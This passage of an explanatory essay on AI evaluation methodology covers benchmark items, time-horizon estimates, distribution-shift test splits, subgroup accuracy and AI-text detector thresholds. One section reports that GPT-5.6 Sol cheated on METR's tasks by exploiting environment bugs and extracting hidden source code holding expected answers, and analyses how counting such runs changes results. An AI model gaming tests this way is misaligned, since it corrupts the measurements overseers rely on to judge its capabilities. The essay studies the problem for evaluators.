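| Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right | A's lead in points, with 95% interval | Questions to drop to put B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | 11 |
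| 300 | 290 | 1.0 (−3.8 to 5.8) | 11 |

In the second case, the lead may well be luck. In the first it probably isn't, but it depends on about a dozen questions. If those all concern one unusual subject that users rarely ask about, A's advantage will mostly disappear in use, and the interval doesn't reflect that risk. Calculating the interval also requires assuming that the items are independent, which is doubtful for a website where the same person can vote many times. The data-dropping check doesn't require that assumption.

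### A few long tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol

A test can have many items but few of the kind that most affects the result. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on software tasks of different lengths. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are over 100 tasks, but few are very long, and the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on those few. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

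A single long task can greatly change a model's time horizon, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, and a model attempts ten tasks of 16 hours each. If it completes six, the odds are 6 to 4 and its time horizon is 24 hours. Seven successes give 37 hours, eight give 64 and nine give 144. METR's estimates use tasks of all lengths, which makes them more stable, but a horizon beyond the longest tasks is still an extrapolation.

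Intervals can be wide for reasons other than a shortage of long tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol presented a further problem, because METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

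- Counting runs with cheating as failures, its usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

The same runs can produce very different results depending on how evaluators count cheating. In a simplified example, a model solves three of ten 16-hour tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 3 in 10 if cheating counts as failure, 3 in 5 if evaluators exclude the runs with cheating, and 8 in 10 if cheating counts as success. The corresponding time horizons are 7, 24 and 64 hours.

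Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, the remaining runs overstate its ability. In METR's evaluation, discarding runs also left several of the long tasks with no data, which is why the interval became so wide. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. This method suits a user who wants to know what work the model will complete without cheating, but it is less suitable for estimating what the model could do at its best.

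The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. At 71 hours, it would be well ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities when it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

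### Faulty test items

Some test items are faulty and may count a correct answer as wrong or an incorrect one as right for every model tested.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software. Automated tests, which the model cannot see, check each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

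The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. For example, the tests for one task covered three bugs when the description covered only one of them.

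The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tasks may therefore have caused a large share of the leading models' remaining failures.

Passing a faulty task can also be a bad sign. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter name that the task description did not give, and the model's written reasoning included information from the software's later release notes. Passing a task that requires such unstated details is evidence that the model saw the answer in training, so a higher score may reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

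The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited only those that o3 often failed. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, more than the 5–10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*.

Epoch AI found even more errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In May 2026, a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

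Models' scores rose after the FrontierMath audit, but their order stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of news and posts. One would expect this if the errors affected all models alike. Suppose a random fifth of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that solves 80% of the problems then scores 64%, and one that solves 70% scores 56%. Both scores are too low and the gap is narrower, but the order is right. The order becomes unreliable when some models can pass faulty items and others cannot, for example because only some have seen the expected answers.

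The removals also changed what the test covers. Seven of the 12 removed problems came from Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, which shrank from 50 problems to 43. Epoch AI normally reports Tier 4 scores on the 41 remaining problems it keeps private, so each of those problems is worth 2.4 percentage points.

### Reporting results that depend on a few items

Evaluators should decide in advance how to handle broken items, ties, timeouts and cheating, just as they should decide in advance how to clean data. If an unforeseen problem requires a new rule, they can publish the result under both the old and new rules.

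Epoch AI gives a good example of how to report exclusions. It leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and it explains the typical causes, such as tests that need internet access. It also checked the effect on one published result. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16.

Epoch AI also calculated the worst case. A model that solved all 484 remaining tasks and none of the excluded ones would score 100% instead of 96.8%, a difference of 3.2 points. The real effect was probably much smaller, since at least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16 excluded tasks. In general, excluding k of n items cannot change an accuracy score by more than k/n. Mean squared error and time horizons have no such limit, so for these measures the evaluator has to calculate the result both with and without the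 doubtful items.

The most useful interval for comparing two models is the one around the difference between their scores, because their separate intervals can overlap even when one model is reliably better on the same questions. The evaluator can also report the smallest number of items found to reverse the models' order and describe what those items have in common, which takes little more work than one extra fit. High influence, like an outlier flag, is only a reason to inspect an item. If inspection reveals a fault, the evaluator should search the whole test for the same fault.

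## Building test sets that contain the changes expected in use

If developers expect a change in use, such as a new hospital or camera, they have to include that change in the test set themselves. They often already have suitable data and only need to split it differently.

### Why a random split cannot reveal a shift

A random split, which sets aside a randomly chosen part of the data for testing, gives the test set the same quirks as the training set. Suppose 40% of a dataset's tissue images come from one hospital, which stains its slides a particular shade of purple. About 40% of the test images will then come from that hospital too. A model that relies on the shade can score well on those images and still fail at a hospital that uses a different stain.

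A random split can also put closely related items on both sides of the split. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained detectors of AI-written text partly on reviews of scientific papers. Several reviews may discuss the same paper, so they kept all the reviews of each paper together when they split the data into training and validation sets.

The way data is split into training and test sets can noticeably change a model's score. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In one, a model predicts how molecules will behave in 128 laboratory tests. With a random split, the model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks active molecules above inactive ones, was 34.4 out of 100. When every test molecule had a core structure absent from the training set, the score was 27.2. A chemist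 searching for new kinds of drug should expect something closer to the lower figure.

### Holding out later months, whole sites and whole groups of users

The right split depends on what will be new when the model is in use.

| What will be new | What to hold out | Example from WILDS |
|---|---|---|
| The date | The latest months or years | Train on satellite images from before 2013, test on images from 2016 onwards |
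| The site | Every item from some sites | Test a tumour detector on a hospital absent from training |
| The device | Every item from some devices | Test an animal classifier on wildlife cameras absent from training |
| The users | Every item from some users | Test on product reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews |

In the tumour dataset, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, models averaged 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals but 70.3% on images from the held-out hospital.

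All the test images in that dataset come from one hospital, so even a very large set of them reveals little about how accuracy varies between hospitals. Holding out each site in turn gives a better idea. Shen and colleagues did the same with ten kinds of text, each time training a detector on nine and testing it on the tenth. The detectors caught between 27% and 87% of the AI-written texts, depending on which kind was held out.

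Developers should not use test scores to choose cleaning rules or a model's settings, so they also need separate held-out sites for choosing settings. Koh and colleagues therefore divided the cameras in the wildlife dataset into three groups, one each for training, choosing settings and testing.

Splitting data by date produces a test set that can include only changes that have already happened. For example, if a recommendation model had been trained on data up to 2018 and tested on data from 2019, the test would have covered a year of ordinary drift, but no change as abrupt as the one in March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted daily life.

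A model may score lower on held-out data because the data is unfamiliar or because it is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart even for a model trained on them. To separate the two causes, they trained another model that also saw some data from the test regions, and compared both models on test images from those regions. The model with regional data scored 63.3% and the model without it scored 49.6%, so unfamiliarity accounted for about 14 points of the drop. Someone deciding whether to use the existing model in a new region needs the 49.6% score, but the 14-point gap is more useful for deciding whether to pay for training data from there.

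### Synthetic corruptions and natural shifts

Developers who have no data from new conditions can alter the data they have. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was long the standard test for image classifiers. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to the test photographs, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each type of corruption, they divide the model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network:

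corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

A model's score is the average of the 15 results, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, which means that it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), so much of its advantage disappeared when the images were corrupted.

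Synthetic corruptions are useful because they change one property of a photograph while the rest of it and its label stay the same, so any extra errors come from that property. But a benchmark of them covers only the corruptions its designers chose. *ImageNet-C* has no occluded, shifted or rotated objects, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. Real changes also come in combinations. A snowstorm darkens the sky, covers the road markings and changes what people wear, while a snow filter only adds flakes to a summer photograph. Koh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can be robust to image corruptions but not to changes between real datasets.

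The severity levels are also hard to compare between corruptions. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used human accuracy as a common scale for 65 combinations of distortion and severity in another image dataset. In 7 of the combinations, people did not do significantly worse than on undistorted images, and in 11 they did not do significantly better than guessing. Each combination had only four participants, so the study could have missed small differences. Still, averaging over all 65 would mix distortions that barely affect human accuracy with distortions that reduce it to about chance.

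Collecting new data can add natural shifts to a test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site, uploads from a similar period and the same labelling instructions. Models were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set. The accuracy of the best model on the original set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

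Random sampling could not explain a drop that large, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. The results also count against the suspicion that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images. Such tuning should have made the newer models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

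The more likely cause was that the new photographs were harder to classify. Recht and colleagues had filtered them using selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that a photograph shows its category. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that errors in measuring this share had biased the comparison. Correcting for the bias left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. A small difference in how people select test images can therefore affect measured accuracy more than years of improvements to models.

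A natural shift shows the combined effect of everything that changed, but usually not which change lowered performance. The size of the drop in one dataset also doesn't reliably predict the drop in others. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops for WILDS and left out several real shifts that had little effect, including some between regions in driving videos and between years in product reviews. The 23-point drop for tumour detection therefore shows how large the effect of changing hospitals can be, but doesn't establish its typical size.

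Some recent tests try to combine realism with control by generating images. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compares the available image sources.

| Source of test images | Realistic | Easy to extend to more classes and changes | Adjustable severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs collected by people | Yes | No | No |
| Synthetic corruptions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rendered 3D objects | Yes | No | Yes |
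| Images generated from text prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| CNS-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CNS-Bench adds small adjustable components to an image generator so that it can gradually change a picture of a car to show the same car in deep snow. It covers 14 changes of weather and style at five severities. In tests of more than 40 classifiers, their ranking depended on both the type of change and its severity. A test with a single level of snow could therefore favour the wrong model for a place with a different amount of snow.

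Generated test images can also be faulty, because the generator sometimes produces a picture that no longer shows the intended object, such as a car. Dünkel and colleagues built a filter that removed 88% of these failures, along with 12% of the valid images. An earlier kind of filter caught 90% of the failures but also removed 36% of the valid images. The valid images it removed were often the hard ones, so models appeared more robust than they were.

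### When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

The stable ranking on ImageNetV2 raises the possibility that developers could choose a model on an ordinary test and expect it to be the best choice on changed data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined this with more than 3,000 trained models. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on changed data against its accuracy on data like the training set. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line:

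Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 95% into 1.64. If a is 0.7 and b is 0, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 81.5% on changed data, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%, so the better model stays ahead.

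The linear fit was close for some shifts, with an R² of 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for 162 models on the later satellite images. Small and large networks fell on the same line, as did much simpler methods. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line.

The line helps developers choose between models, but they cannot know its slope or height for a new shift without labelled data from that shift or a way to estimate accuracy without labels. The line also fails in some important cases, such as tumour detection at a new hospital, where models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The ordinary test was almost useless for choosing between those models.

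Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. Suppose each class is a cloud of points, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction and rescales them. Linear classifiers then fall close to a line if there are many features, the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned, and the spread of the points keeps the same shape. Consistent with this theory, the fit was poor (R² of 0.44) when the researchers added plain random noise to small photographs, and much better (0.93) when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs.

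The direction of the shift matters when models rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. Suppose shape identifies a vehicle correctly 85% of the time everywhere, while colour identifies it correctly 95% of the time in the training data and 10% of the time in a new country. A model that uses colour beats one that uses shape on the ordinary test, 95% to 85%, but loses to it in the new country, 10% to 85%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also cause models that do better on familiar data to do worse on changed data.

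*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a similar result for vehicle detection. When the researchers strengthened the link between vehicle colour and type from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but detection performance for trucks on a test without the link fell by 21%. This is only indirect evidence, because the training data changed as well, but it shows how a test that shares the training set's bias can make a model look better as it becomes more dependent on a shortcut.

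Developers can check whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut by testing it on data where the shortcut no longer works. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested models that learn to classify sounds from a few examples, using ordinary tests and tests with increasingly misleading background sounds. Accuracy fell at each step. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that discourages a model from using features whose link to the answer varies between parts of the training data. In all nine combinations of text dataset and shortcut, ordinary training did better on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the researchers reversed the shortcut, IRM did better in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

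But a method that overcomes an artificial shortcut may still fail in a real change of setting. When Koh and colleagues tried IRM on WILDS, it did no better than ordinary training on eight of the nine datasets where they could apply it. On images from new wildlife cameras, IRM scored 15.1 and ordinary training scored 31.0. IRM did better only on a dataset of online comments, and the researchers attribute that gain to how often their version of the method sampled comments from minority groups during training.

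A test for shortcuts should also include ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) took two models that answer questions about images and fine-tuned them on examples where common shortcuts fail. As these examples became more varied, the models got better on new shortcut cases but worse on other images. A test with only shortcut cases would not have shown the decline.

### Reweighting a test to match the mix in use

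Even when a test contains the right kinds of input, it may contain them in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each test item in proportion to how much more common its kind is in use than in the test. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

and the weighted accuracy is the total weight of the items the model got right, divided by the total weight of all items.

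Take again the classifier that is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images, and suppose the test has 900 day images and 100 night images. If use will be half day and half night, each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The model is right on 855 day images and 60 night images, so the weighted accuracy is

(855 × 0.556 + 60 × 5) / (900 × 0.556 + 100 × 5) = 775/1,000 = 77.5%

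This matches the accuracy calculated earlier for the even mix, and nobody had to collect or label another image. The cost is precision, because 100 night images now determine half the result. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted items would give similar precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

So the weighted test of 1,000 images is about as precise as an unweighted test of 360. The formula is only a guide, since it ignores which images are harder to predict. With 360 images, the 95% margin of error around 77.5% would be ±4.3 points. The actual margin is about ±4.9 points, because the model's results vary more on night images than on day images. A new test with 500 day images and 500 night images would reduce the margin to about ±2.3 points.

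When a kind of input is very rare in the test set, weighting it up to match its share in use sharply reduces the effective sample size. With 999 day images and one night image, weighted so that day and night count equally, the effective sample size is about 4, and the score depends largely on whether the model gets the night image right.

If the test has no night images, their weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. The model is right on 95% of the day images, which represent half the inputs, but its accuracy on the other half is unknown. However the day images are weighted, overall accuracy could be anything from 47.5%, if the model fails on every night image, to 97.5%, if it succeeds on every one.

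Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for a change in the shares of known groups and "domain generalization" for the arrival of groups absent from training. Weighting can correct a test for changed shares, but not for a group missing from the test, because there are no items to weight. It also cannot fill a gap within a group, such as a lack of night images taken through a scratched lens. Weighting works only if the right answer for a given input stays the same, so it cannot correct for concept shift.

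### Accuracy on the worst-served subgroup

Weighting requires a guess about the mix in use. When developers can't make one, or when a system has to work for everyone, they can report accuracy for each subgroup and pay particular attention to the lowest:

worst-subgroup accuracy = min over g of accuracy(g)

A model's accuracy on any mixture of the tested subgroups will be at least as high as its lowest subgroup accuracy, as long as it does as well within each subgroup as it did on the test.

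How developers define subgroups determines which failures they can see. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines each group by both a property of the input and the right answer. The online comments in WILDS show why. A model that classifies comments as toxic or harmless may learn to treat mentions of a religion or ethnic group as a sign of toxicity. It would then do well on toxic comments that mention the group and badly on harmless ones, and a single figure for all comments about the group could hide the problem. Koh and colleagues scored toxic and harmless comments separately for each of eight demographic groups. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but the lowest of the 16 figures was 56.0%.

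The subgroup on which a model performs worst is often small, so the model's accuracy on it is hard to measure. The 95% margin of error is at most about ±1 percentage point with 10,000 items, ±5 with 400 and ±10 with 100. If 1% of a random sample of 10,000 images show a pedestrian next to a stop sign, the developer has only 100 such images and would need a random sample of 40,000 to get 400. It is usually cheaper to collect 400 of them deliberately and then give them less weight in the overall score.

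Picking the lowest of many figures also introduces a bias. Suppose a model has exactly 90% accuracy on each of 20 subgroups, and the test has 50 items from each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 81.5% on average. The gap between the lowest score and the true 90% grows with more subgroups or fewer items in each.

Developers can reduce this bias by defining the subgroups before they see the results and setting a minimum size for each. They can also retest the lowest-scoring subgroup with fresh data, because the second score was not chosen for being low. When there are thousands of subgroups, the lowest score is hardly meaningful. For product reviews, Koh and colleagues therefore reported accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile, which was 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%.

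Some failures are too serious to be measured only as part of an average. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) notes that a standard test counts every error equally, even though a self-driving car that misclassifies a pedestrian has made a far more serious error than one that misclassifies a can on the street. The paper recommends a practice from software engineering, which is to write specific test cases for situations that must not go wrong. Developers should report the results of these cases separately, because the cases deliberately overrepresent rare dangers and the share that a model passes does not estimate how often it will succeed in ordinary use.

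### AI-text detectors and the choice of threshold

Even a test with new kinds of input can be misleading if researchers report the wrong measure. A detector of AI-written text gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and its user picks a threshold above which to treat a text as AI-written. The threshold and the resulting error rates are the detector's operating point. Researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

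A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose 5% of human texts score higher than every machine text, and the other 95% score lower. The AUROC is 0.95. But a teacher who wants to accuse at most 1% of honest students must set the threshold among those top-scoring human texts, where the detector catches no machine-written text.

Shen and colleagues found a similar result in real detectors. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on several collections of human-written and machine-written text, then tested each detector on the other collections. The table shows the results for a detector trained on 1,000 texts from the MIRAGE collection.

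| Test texts | AUROC | Machine texts detected when 1% of human texts are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE (same collection) | 0.976 | 78.4% |
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 0.995 | 89.1% |
| FAID (academic writing) | 0.920 | 4.2% |
| MAGE (ten kinds of text) | 0.605 | 11.9% |

On FAID, the detector missed almost 96% of the machine texts, although its AUROC fell only modestly, to 0.920. It caught a smaller share of machine texts there than on MAGE, where its AUROC was close to chance. The peer-review results show that an unfamiliar collection can also be easier than the original one.

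The researchers also tested the effect of changing only the kind of text. They trained detectors on nine of the ten kinds in MAGE and tested them on the one left out. Average AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.982 for a detector trained and tested on all ten. The share of machine-generated texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell further, from 80.1% to 58.8%.

Even 58.8% is optimistic for a user who keeps a fixed threshold. Of the 5,000 human texts in the experiment, 3,019 (60.4%) scored at least 0.95, so a user with that threshold would have flagged most of the human texts as machine-written. The AUROC could stay high because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every human text scores 0.96 and every machine text scores 0.99, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.95 flags every text. Finding a better threshold requires human-written texts from the new domain.

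Adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine texts, all labelled, from each new domain raised the detection rate from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the adapted and original detectors raised it to 69.0%, though part of this gain may be due to the researchers choosing the best of several combination methods they had tried.

Low false-positive rates are hard to measure with small test sets. Each domain in the MAGE experiment had 500 human texts, so a 1% false-positive rate means five texts, and one or two unusual ones could move the threshold. A detector that wrongly flags five of the 500 could plausibly have a true false-positive rate from 0.3% to 2.3%. With 4,000 human texts from the domain, the margin of error around 1% would shrink to about ±0.3 percentage points.

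## Testing language models when the training distribution is unknown

To test a model on data from a hospital or year it wasn't trained on, a tester has to know which hospitals and years are in the training data. Large language models are trained on much of the public web, and their developers rarely publish the full list of sources. Outside testers therefore can't tell whether a given prompt is new to the model, and have to use substitutes for held-out data.

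### Why "out of distribution" is hard to define

According to *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the training data is unknown for most models that answer questions about images, because these models are either closed or released with their parameters but not their data.

Even if the training data were published, testers could not always tell whether an input is out of distribution. A fox is out of distribution for a classifier of cats and dogs because the classifier has no fox category. A model trained on the web has no fixed list of categories, and its training data almost certainly include foxes. A particular combination may still be new, such as a sea shanty that sets out a fox's tenancy agreement, but there is no agreed threshold for how unusual a combination must be to count as out of distribution.

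Language models also learn in stages, with pretraining on web text followed by fine-tuning on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. A prompt can resemble the pretraining text and still be unlike any of the fine-tuning examples.

Because the training data is unavailable, Lin and colleagues look for common objects that are out of place in a scene or have an unusual form. They select candidates using programs that score how well a caption fits an image, and people then check them. The resulting test has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions. This method partly selects for items that are difficult for existing models rather than items absent from their training data, so some of the low scores may result from how the items were chosen.

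Tests of text models commonly use three other substitutes.

| Substitute | What the tester knows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the fine-tuning prompts | How far new prompts differ from those in the last stage of training | Whether the web data contained similar text |
| Controlled changes to a prompt | Exactly what changed | How often real users write that way |
| Data dated after training | That the model has not seen this exact text | Whether it closely resembles older text |

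A recent date is limited evidence that a text differs from the training data. An arithmetic exercise written last week can be almost identical to thousands of older ones. A question about last week's election is new, but it mainly tests whether the model has up-to-date information. Revised versions of old texts are more informative. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' reading comprehension declined as passages differed more from the versions in the pretraining data.

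### LENS: fine-tuning on one group's prompts and testing on another's

Seegmiller and Preum published the LENS framework in April 2026. They avoid the problem of unknown pretraining data by fine-tuning two copies of the same pretrained model on different sets of real prompts, so any systematic difference between the copies comes from the fine-tuning data.

The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for consent to publish their conversations. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and answer of each English conversation and removed duplicate prompts, which left 479,000 pairs. They divided the pairs in three ways.

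| Division | Groups | Settings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts | 64 | Train on periods 0 to 2, test on period 5 |
| User group | 8 groups, by date of first use and prompts per day | 56 | Train on early, light users, test on late, heavy users |
| Place | 9 cities and regions | 72 | Train on Tokyo, test on California |

Each of the 192 settings follows the same procedure:

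1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on prompts from the training group, using the answers in WildChat as targets.
2. Fine-tune another copy on prompts that match the test group. Seegmiller and Preum call this copy the oracle.
3. Give both copies 100 test prompts that were in neither training set.
4. Ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which answer is better or whether they tie.

They did this with three pretrained models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned each one separately on 27 training sets, for a total of 81 fine-tuned models, not counting the oracles, and made 57,600 comparisons.

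To measure how much the training and test prompts differed, they used MAUVE, a score that Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written with human text. It converts each prompt into an embedding and groups similar embeddings into clusters. The shares of the two sets of prompts in each cluster form two histograms, P and Q. MAUVE then compares both histograms with mixtures of the two:

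R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P ln(P/R), which is zero when two histograms are identical. Each value of λ gives a point with the coordinates

(e^(−c·KL(Q‖R_λ)), e^(−c·KL(P‖R_λ)))

where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. It is 1 for identical histograms and close to 0 for histograms with no overlap.

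MAUVE can be much lower than the percentage of prompts that two sets have in common. Suppose 80% of each set falls in shared clusters, in the same proportions, and the remaining 20% falls in clusters that the other set lacks. With c = 5, MAUVE is 0.5, and it drops to 0.05 if only 40% of each set falls in shared clusters. The results for time and place were close to these two values.

| Division | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
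|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random sets of prompts | 0.96 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

### What a 73% loss rate means

On average, the models lost 73% of their comparisons with the oracle, which does not mean that their accuracy fell by 73%. If two models answer all 100 questions correctly, but one follows the requested format slightly better in 73 cases, the other has a loss rate of 73% even though its accuracy is 100%.

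A loss rate also has to be compared with the win rate. Two equally good models that tie in 16% of comparisons would each lose 42%. The 44% loss rate for time is therefore close to what we would expect with no shift, and the seven-point gap between losses and wins is better evidence of a decline. For user groups and places, the gap is more than 85 points.

MAUVE did not predict the size of that gap across the three divisions, which were by user group, time and place. By this measure, prompts from different user groups differed least, yet models tested on a new user group lost far more often than models tested on prompts from a different time. MAUVE was more informative within a division. As the delay between training and test prompts grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate tended to rise. Models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California had a MAUVE of 0.54 and a loss rate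 of 77%, below the 88% average for places.

Part of the difference may come from the study's design. In the time division, the oracle's training data covered all periods up to the test period, so much of it resembled the other model's data. For user groups and places, the two training sets came from entirely separate groups. Heavy users often reuse templates, and Seegmiller and Preum found several variants of one template among the few prompts they read by hand. Removing exact duplicates doesn't remove such variants, so the oracle may have trained on near-copies of some test prompts. That would raise the other model's loss rate even if the groups' needs were otherwise similar.

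The study used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on at most 10,000 prompts each. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the smaller ones, but the leading models are far larger and learn from much more varied prompts, so the loss rates may not apply to them. Using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness, because the target answers also came from OpenAI models and GPT-4o may have scored answers higher for resembling that style.

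Seegmiller and Preum also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. It was close to the value for random sets of prompts, perhaps because the models were pretrained on so much varied text. A prompt can therefore have typical perplexity and still receive a worse answer.

### Typos and tone in patient messages

Controlled changes test whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording or formatting changes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 patient messages, some from a Reddit forum and some written by GPT-4 for imaginary cancer patients, and made nine versions of each. Some versions had typos, extra spaces or only capital letters, while others had a more anxious or more dramatic ("colourful") tone, or a different gender. The researchers left out cases where gender could matter medically.

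Four language models answered every version three times. One of the four, Llama-3-8B, then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

Language models can also change their advice when the message stays the same, because their output is partly random. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore compared runs on altered messages with repeated runs on the original. For example, if a model changes its advice in 10% of repeated runs and in 17% of runs with typos, the typos account for seven percentage points.

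| Change to the message | Increase in changed advice about managing at home (points) | Increase in wrong advice to manage at home (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Swapped gender | 7.8 | 5.1 |
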